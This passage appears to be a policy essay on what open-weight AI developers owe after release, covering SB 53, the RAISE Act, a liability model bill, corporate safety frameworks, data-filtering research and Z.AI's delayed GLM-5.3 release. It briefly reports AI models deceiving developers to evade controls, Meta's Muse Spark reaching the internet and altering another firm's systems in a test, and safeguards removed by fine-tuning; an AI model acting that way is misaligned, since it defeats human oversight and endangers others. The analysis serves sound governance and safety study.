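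A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and has no shutdown duty. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor the largest Llama 3.1 model reaches it. The law still covers a model above the threshold if its weights are published, because the definition of deployment includes letting other people modify or copy the model.

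Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gets at, changes or steals the weights without authorisation, and a person is hurt or killed;
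- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- people lose control of the model, and it causes injury or death;
- outside a test, the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first kind hardly fits an open release, since the licence usually lets people obtain and modify the weights. The second matters most for misuse, but its threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

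Suppose criminals use a derivative of a released model to lock a hospital's records, and one patient dies. A developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report this within days. In California it probably wouldn't have to, because only one person died and the criminals controlled the model throughout. Under both sets of rules, the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

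New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to file reports, instead of 15 days. Neither law requires a developer to warn the people who use its weights or to publish a fix.

Federal law could also override, or pre-empt, both state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could stop a state from enforcing one. A developer would therefore need to check that these duties still apply.

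### The federal government as the monitor

Federal officials had earlier considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for good. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it, and be ready to act. Officials might compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, but the government and the researchers it supported would do most of the monitoring.

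NTIA proposed measuring, among other things, how long it takes for a new ability in the leading closed models to appear in open ones. If that gap were usually six months, for example, officials who saw a closed model break into a new kind of system would have about six months to prepare for an open one that could do the same. Measuring the gap is a sensible use of the time before release. But NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released a dangerous model. A restriction could then prevent the release of later models, but it couldn't recall that one.

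In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open weights. MacCarthy finds this exclusion hard to defend. A plan to release a model's weights is a poor reason to review the model less carefully. News emerged that August that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Days after disclosing this, Meta promised to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026).

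Including open models would not by itself create a continuing duty, because the programme seems to examine models before release. MacCarthy wants Congress to also require ongoing risk assessment and mitigation for both open and closed models. The government could also ban open models that failed, and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. MacCarthy compares this to gun bans, which work even though some criminals ignore them. A model ban would be harder to enforce, because people can copy a model but not a confiscated gun. Still, it would probably keep a dangerous model out of most companies' products, and the government can order hosts to act, while a developer can only ask for their help.

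### A bill that makes the developer a manufacturer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, proposes relying on lawsuits instead. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill, a ready-made text that state legislators can introduce. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

The bill would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers, settling the argument over whether weights are a product. Its suggested threshold is 10²⁶ operations, but it also covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a "frontier AI model", which it defines by capability. A smaller coding model could qualify if it could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure without anyone controlling it. The bill has no exemption for free or non-commercial releases, so a university might face the same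 rules as Meta.

A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other things, whether the developer:

- monitored the model after release and gave people a way to report harm;
- investigated reports promptly and then mitigated the problem, updated the model or withdrew it;
- documented known limitations in a form that other companies could use.

None of these independently requires a developer to act. A developer that ignored every report would break no rule until somebody was hurt and sued, but its inaction would then count against it. The model could also be defective for failure to warn if the developer knew, or should have known, of a risk and didn't adequately warn distributors and users.

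The model bill's biggest change is to reverse New York's rule from *Smith v Minster*, which protects manufacturers against design claims when somebody else removes a key safety feature. The reversal applies to changes to the model that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Everybody who releases weights now knows that people will fine-tune them to remove refusals, so in the misuse case the developer would usually remain the manufacturer. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective and caused the harm. Companies that host a model or fine-tune it for resale could be liable alongside the developer, which would give them a reason to pass warnings on.

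The bill's record-keeping requirement suits hosted models much better than open ones. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years after release, including logs of how the model behaved, and a court could hold missing records against them. An open-weight developer has its own test results and incident reports but has no logs from copies run on other people's computers. A fair court would not punish it for lacking logs it couldn't collect, but the bill would be better if it said so.

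The bill would also cover harm that happens after it takes effect, however old the model is. That makes sense for released weights, because old copies stay dangerous. But it is hard on a developer that can no longer reconsider the release, although the developer could still publish a warning.

### China's guidance and its binding rules

On September 14, 2026, TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Concern about open models had already been growing. When the previous version came out, Sheehan and Singer highlighted its treatment of the abuse of open-source models in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

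The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. The interviewer adds that the new version sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models.

In Tse and colleagues' summary of the provisions for developers, model providers and open-source communities should write shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. (Their text attributes this to version 2.0, but they cite version 3.0.) Such a notice would help users who see it when they download the model, but the summary mentions no duty to send another if someone finds a fault later.

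China has binding rules for generative AI services, the Interim Measures of 2023, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that these apply to both open and closed models. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report to the authorities. This duty falls on whoever offers a service to the public in China. DeepSeek would have to act if it found such content in its own chatbot, but if another company ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 for its customers, that company would be the provider.

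### A released model that turns out to be unacceptable

Tse and colleagues' own framework deals more directly with a developer that later regrets a release. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models with ordinary precautions, need to restrict or phase the release of yellow ones, and should withhold red ones. If a developer reclassifies a model as red after publishing its weights, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses".

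The framework never defines that phrase, but it suggests what the responses might include. Hubs and hosting companies could check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Developers could monitor publicly hosted derivatives, and the whole industry could share early warnings and respond to incidents together. All of these measures could help, but no one in particular has to act first. A developer might wait for the hubs to act while the hubs wait for the developer to tell them of a problem.

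It is also unclear when a developer should reconsider a model's zone. Under the framework, a developer should retest a model after material changes to its training, tools or form of release, and periodically review whether capabilities are adding up across releases. The developer makes many of those changes itself, but a new finding about a model could also be a reason to reconsider its zone. For example, Lee found that Z.AI's own GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Somebody at Z.AI would have to decide whether such a finding was serious enough to reclassify the model, but the framework doesn't specify who would decide or set a deadline.

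A developer could fill this gap fairly easily by naming the employee who decides, requiring a decision within a week of a credible report, and listing the hubs, hosts and security agencies to contact if the decision is red. This would not retrieve any copies, but it would avoid wasting the first few weeks.

### What companies have promised

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, contains a more definite promise. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on the risks of each frontier release and says it will update the report promptly if circumstances materially change its assessment. Its examples include the model's involvement in a major incident and a move from a closed deployment to an open one. Meta also says the standards apply to open, hosted and closed deployments.

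An updated report is the closest thing to a warning in the framework, because users can read it. But the framework covers only three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Insecure code from an ordinary coding model would rarely qualify. In its promise, Meta also doesn't specify how many days "promptly" means or whether it would notify the publishers of derivatives.

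Meta names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as responsible for the framework. It runs an incident response programme that uses internal and outside sources, and reports critical incidents "as appropriate". It promises to watch for malicious cyber use across its products, but lists better monitoring after deployment as a subject for future research. It does not promise to track or test other people's derivatives.

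Meta's record illustrates the weakness of voluntary promises. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one at the time. The new version of the framework adds that commitment but relaxes another rule. Under the old version, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It may now release such a model once mitigations have reduced the risk.

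California law could make some of these promises enforceable. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Meta relies on its Scaling Framework to comply with SB 53, failing to update a report after a major incident could violate the law. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less or to use vague wording like "as appropriate".

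Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released the open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, has said much less about the period after release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) is mainly about testing models and widening access in stages. Before publishing the weights, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and concluded that they added little risk beyond existing open models. The test was reasonable, but new tools or training methods could make its conclusion out of date. The company doesn't promise to repeat the test, though it plans a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

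Thinking Machines has a standing channel for security researchers. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the company to working with them to verify, remedy and responsibly disclose the problems they report. If the company also applied this policy to harmful model behaviour, a researcher who found the fault in the flaw case would at least know whom to tell.

### Dividing the work among several companies

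After its 2024 workshop with GitHub, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, listed 15 measures and the companies best placed to carry out each one. It recommends that developers watch forums and social media for misuse of their models, and that developers, hosting services and application makers all give people a way to report incidents. It says hosting services and application makers should act against users who break the rules, since a developer of downloaded weights has no accounts to suspend. For downloaded models, hosting services are also better placed than developers to publish regular figures on use and violations.

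Partnership on AI also asks developers and hosts to write "decommissioning" policies that set out when to stop hosting a model, change its licence or end support. It calls this a way to "recall" a model but concedes that the developer can't decommission systems that other people have built. "Withdrawal" would be more accurate, and safer for an American company, because announcing a recall can create a legal duty.

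Özcan and colleagues would give governments more of the work. In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they ask national security and cybersecurity agencies to set up teams that track AI misuse and systems that collect incident reports. Their recommendations for developers concentrate on deciding which models to release and how. This division makes sense for attacks that involve several models, since no single developer would see the pattern. But an agency would still depend on developers to explain which versions were affected and whether a fix existed.

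### The duties side by side

The table lists only what each instrument would have people do after release. In the row for China's framework, a dash means only that Tse and colleagues mention no such provision.

| Instrument and status | Warn | Monitor | Mitigate | Discourage old versions | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | – | – | Only what a large developer's own framework promises | – | Critical safety incidents |
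| New York's RAISE Act (law, due to start in 2027) | – | – | Much as in California | – | Critical safety incidents |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | – | – | Shut down copies the developer controls | – | Safety incidents |
| NTIA (advice) | – | Mostly the government's task | The government may act if risks grow | – | Possible compulsory disclosures |
| Future of Life Institute (model bill) | Liability for failing to warn | Counts in court | Counts in court | Withdrawal counts in court | – |
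| TC260 (guidance) | Explain risks to people who download | – | – | – | – |
| Tse and colleagues (voluntary) | Shared early warnings | Feedback and public derivatives | "Ecosystem-level responses" | – | – |
| Meta (company promise) | Update the public risk report | Its own products and reported incidents | Re-evaluate safeguards from time to time | – | Critical incidents, "as appropriate" |
| Thinking Machines (company promise) | Disclose reported flaws | Accept reports | Remedy reported flaws | – | – |
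| Partnership on AI (advice) | Keep guidance for users current | Forums, social media and feedback | Incident response policy | Decommissioning policy | Share incident data |
| Centre for Future Generations (advice) | – | Government teams | Government teams | – | National reporting systems |

Very few of these duties say who must act, what event requires action, and by when.

| Duty | Who | Trigger | Deadline |
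|---|---|---|---|
| Report under SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | It discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Report under the RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Publish a changed framework under SB 53 | Large developer | It makes a material change | 30 days |
| Update Meta's risk report | Meta | A major incident or other material change | "Promptly" |
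| Warn under the model bill | Developer and others in the supply chain | They know, or should know, of a risk | None stated |
| Respond to a newly red model | Nobody named | The developer reclassifies it | None stated |

Only the first three rows, all from state law, set a fixed number of days. Two require reports to officials, and the third requires public disclosure of a company's procedures, not of faults in a particular model. Officials could pass on what they learn, but users of the faulty coding model would be unlikely to hear about the fault that way, because its developer would probably not have to report it.

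The column on old versions is nearly empty, even though people keep using old versions for a long time, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Log4j. Partnership on AI's decommissioning policy comes closest to a duty, but it mainly covers ending hosting and support. None of these instruments clearly requires a developer to mark the old version as unsafe, link to a replacement, or ask the makers of popular software to stop offering the old version by default. These steps are among the easiest available, and a developer that controls its own download page could take the first two in an afternoon.

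## How much can fairly be asked of a developer who has lost control?

When an old model causes trouble, somebody has to do the warning, repairing and watching. The duty could fall on whoever controls the model now, whoever created the risk, whoever is most able to help, or whoever makes money from the model. These are largely the same people in the flaw case, but often different people in the misuse case.

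### Control after release

Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that people should answer for the choices they controlled. A developer controls the training, testing, documentation and decision to release. A model hub controls what it displays about a model's origin and which security checks it runs. A company that builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal and favours open weights, compares this to American rules on drink-driving. Drivers have a legal alcohol limit, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later causes harm.

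On this view, a company that puts a login page written by the faulty coding model online is mainly responsible for checking it, and a criminal is responsible for the fraud. The developer still has duties, because it controls what it tells people. Buytaert points out that Drupal isn't responsible for a fraudulent website somebody builds with its code. But when someone reports a vulnerability, Drupal's security team prepares a fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

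Under a principle based only on present control, a developer that hosts its model would have to watch for misuse but could escape that duty by publishing the weights. Buytaert partly avoids this problem by counting the release itself among the developer's choices.

### Creating a risk that nobody can undo

A developer that publishes weights chooses to create a risk it can't later remove. That is a reason to think it owes continued care, even if publishing them was a good choice. American negligence law has a similar rule for people who create a continuing risk. Someone who digs a well for a village does it a favour, but should still warn the villagers if they learn that the water is bad.

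This argument is strong in the flaw case, because the fault came from the developer's own training. It is weaker in the misuse case, because the harm also depends on a criminal's decision, and plenty of useful products help criminals. A maker of kitchen knives doesn't have to follow up on every knife. The developer's duty should probably depend on how much the release added to what criminals could already do, and on whether the developer could foresee it. If its own tests showed that people could easily remove the safeguards, it can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the misuse.

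Often the developer won't know whether it contributed to a harm, for example when a security company describes a model that may or may not derive from the developer's weights. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, asks what people should do when they accept responsibility for harms they contribute to but are unsure whether they contributed to a particular one. Courts handle such doubts with rules about the burden and standard of proof. A developer could require stronger evidence for more serious responses. A plausible report would be enough to test the model or alert its host, but the developer would need much better evidence before publicly accusing the uploader.

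### Who can help most cheaply?

*The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post about the philosopher David Miller, describes the principle that the people most able to put something right should be responsible for doing so. If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach seems to have the greatest duty to help. Miller objects that the idea of ability mixes up how effective someone's help would be with how much helping would burden them.

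A large developer usually has both the knowledge and the money to correct a fault in its model. It has the training data and the test results, so it can measure a coding fault and retrain the model more cheaply than anyone else. A volunteer who released a model alone may know best what went wrong, but retraining might cost more than they earn in a year. A hosting company could easily pay for the retraining but wouldn't know how to do it. It would be fairer to ask the volunteer to explain the fault and the host to provide the computing time.

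When someone misuses the model, outsiders can often do more than the developer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) cites banks that block transactions, platforms that moderate content and security companies that close vulnerabilities. The developer can help most by telling them what it has learned.

A rule based on ability could also punish good record-keeping, because a developer with a long contact list and careful test results would owe more than one that had thrown its own away. The rule should therefore count what a developer could easily have kept, as well as what it still has.

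Companies that make money from a model have a reason to share the cost. Tse and colleagues describe customer checks and monitoring by hubs and deployers as the main controls that remain after release. Their point is right for hosted copies, although Z.AI, which helped write their framework, would benefit if other companies did this work. Profit is a poor guide to who should pay when copies are run privately, because the person who gains most may be a criminal using the model.

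None of the companies that funded, published and hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5 took clear responsibility for it. Runway controlled the download page, so it was best placed to post a warning about the abuse images. It would have been fair to ask Stability AI and the paid hosts to help pay for a safer version.

### What impossibility excuses

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. A developer can't retrieve every copy of a released model, so it has no duty to do so. That argument works, but the developer may still have other duties. Someone who has lost a borrowed book can't return it, but can still admit the loss and offer to replace it.

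Each possible duty has to be judged separately. Even if thousands of copies are beyond its control, the developer can still ask hubs to take down an unsafe derivative, tell users about a fault, and help a software maintainer fix a security hole that the model exploits.

A duty to try shouldn't require steps that have no chance of working. A takedown request to a hub is worth making because it may put off casual users, but emailing a criminal gang to ask it to delete its copy would be pointless.

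The developer can't recall the weights, but it put itself in that position by releasing them. A tenant who gambles away the rent can't pay it when it's due, but the landlord still has a complaint. If the developer released the model carelessly, other people can fairly blame it for the release, though not for failing to recall the weights afterwards. A developer that was careful may deserve no blame, but it should still tell people about the danger and help where it can, because those duties don't depend on having done anything wrong.

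### Old models and dissolved companies

A developer becomes less able to repair a model as staff leave and it loses track of the training data and methods. A duty to repair can therefore end fairly early. Passing on credible warnings is much easier, so that duty could last as long as the developer exists and people use the model.

The misuse case needs a different test, because a warning about an old model protects hardly anybody if newer open models give criminals the same help at lower cost. The duty to warn about the old model could then fade even if many copies remain. But the warning should move to the newer models instead of disappearing. Otherwise each developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

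A dissolved company has no duties, because it has no staff or money to carry them out. A company therefore has to arrange a handover to a hub or a steward while it still exists, ideally before it publishes the weights. A well-funded company could also set aside money to answer reports for a few years. A two-person research group probably couldn't, but it could at least name a third person who can edit the model's page.

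A company that buys the model's name and download page should take on the duties that depend on controlling them. Otherwise, a developer could get rid of those duties by selling the page to a company with no interest in the model.

### The advantage of not looking

Suppose a rule penalises only developers that know of a serious fault and do nothing. Checking for faults costs *K*, there is a chance *p* of finding one, and acting on it costs *C*. A developer that looks expects to pay

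*K* + *pC*,

and a developer that doesn't look pays nothing. If developers are also liable for faults they *should* have known about, the expected cost of not looking is

*p* × *d* × *D*,

where *D* is the damages and *d* is the chance that victims can prove their case. Take invented values of $50,000 for *K*, 10% for *p*, $200,000 for *C*, $5 million for *D* and 20% for *d*. Looking then costs $70,000 and not looking costs $100,000, assuming that prompt action prevents the damages. But if *d* is only 10%, not looking costs $50,000 and becomes the cheaper choice again. That could easily happen with open weights, because victims often can't tell which model harmed them.

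The simplest remedy is to require a few basic checks, such as reading fault reports, whether or not the developer suspects a problem. It is fairly easy to prove that a developer skipped them. In the second version of the example, a guaranteed fine of just over $20,000 for skipping the checks would make it cheaper to do them.

Lawmakers could also reduce the penalties for a developer that finds a fault, reports it and acts promptly, but they shouldn't do so for one that hides the fault. Researchers could send a dated copy of each serious report to a hub or public agency, so that the developer couldn't later deny receiving the report.

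### More care before release

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that irreversibility puts considerable pressure on developers to get their practices right before release.

One response, recommended by Tse and colleagues, is to set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for hosted ones, because a host can restrict access and watch for misuse. They also want developers to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights. The relevant comparison is between the model with and without its safeguards, and they cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger.

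Zhang adds that developers should specify which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money and available time. Otherwise, a claim that the model is "safe" is hard to interpret. For example, a safeguard that takes a few hundred dollars and some expertise to remove might stop a bored teenager but not an organised gang.

These tests can't fully replace care after release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

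### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained suspicious biology terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

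O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions about related biology to avoid working with dangerous material. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, but about as well on general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

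The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid one of the later safeguards. Filtering could therefore help honest companies, which sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

But a model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Filtering would probably do little to stop a model from writing convincing fraudulent emails, because that takes no rare knowledge.

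Later work has made the protection look weaker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing power. Getting that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research data and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create.

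Maiwald and colleagues also ran an experiment on models that work with proteins instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving such proteins but left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the models happened to be represented, not from the missing knowledge.

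Other researchers are trying to improve data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports better results from removing individual tokens than whole documents, especially in larger models, but advises against making filtering the only safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at an unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone did. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in its original training.

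Filtering training data is worth doing when the danger comes from specific knowledge, since it takes few resources and its effects can survive fine-tuning for harmless purposes. But the evidence doesn't justify relying on it against a determined attacker who has the relevant data.

### Z.AI's two-week wait

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and reported that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

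Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability developed "faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them grew more than intended. Filtering the original training text would probably not have prevented this skill, because the model gained it largely through practice.

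The delay gave defenders a head start, but it was short compared with the two months that Windows users had before WannaCry. Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still pending. By early September, the full model's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions.

Z.AI could also have told users more. The model card listed 16 capability benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation, so readers couldn't tell what was learned in those two weeks. Tse and colleagues use the release to illustrate how developers can choose a suitable release channel. Z.AI's approach was better than publishing everything on the first day, but without the safety results outsiders can't judge whether the model was ready.

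People also disagreed about how much danger there was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". American and British government testers, however, had found in July that another leading open model, Kimi K3, could not carry out the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But in Z.AI's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, well below the newer GLM-5.3, so its failure is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3. Lee later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which suggests that Z.AI was right to worry.

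### The price of caution

Holding back a model has drawbacks too. AI Frontiers argues that if open models always stay behind the best closed ones, users and businesses will depend on a few large companies whose models they can't inspect or adapt. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help it investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models.

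AI Frontiers argues that restrictions should rest on confident evidence of serious risk, and wrote in August 2025 that there was little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. The case for caution about cyberattacks has become considerably stronger since then. Buytaert proposes a similarly demanding test. Before blocking a release, governments should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

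Comparing a model with existing tools can hide a gradual increase in risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up across releases, even when each looks acceptable. If 20 releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, it would end up more than two and a half times as high as before the first release.

A rough calculation shows why irreversibility can justify some delay but not an endless one. Suppose that users gain $10 million from each week a model is available, and that the model has a 2% chance of a hidden danger that would cause $2 billion of damage. Suppose also that two weeks of testing would catch the danger 60% of the time, and that the developer would then hold the model back. The delay costs $20 million and prevents $24 million of damage on average. If two more weeks would raise the chance of catching the danger to only 75%, they would cost another $20 million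 and prevent just $6 million more damage on average.

If the possible damage were $10 billion, the second delay would prevent an expected $30 million of it and be worthwhile. People who disagree about how cautious to be may therefore mostly disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be, which is the hardest number to estimate.

Some precautions deprive the public of very little. Even AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers of the most advanced models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record why they decided to publish. The Centre for Future Generations also recommends that developers plan for staged release, including ways for researchers to work with a model without receiving the raw weights.

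The right amount of caution also depends on how much a later fix could achieve. If the main worry is that a coding model may write some insecure code, the developer can reasonably release it after ordinary testing. The developer has much more reason to wait if criminals could use the model to attack hospitals.
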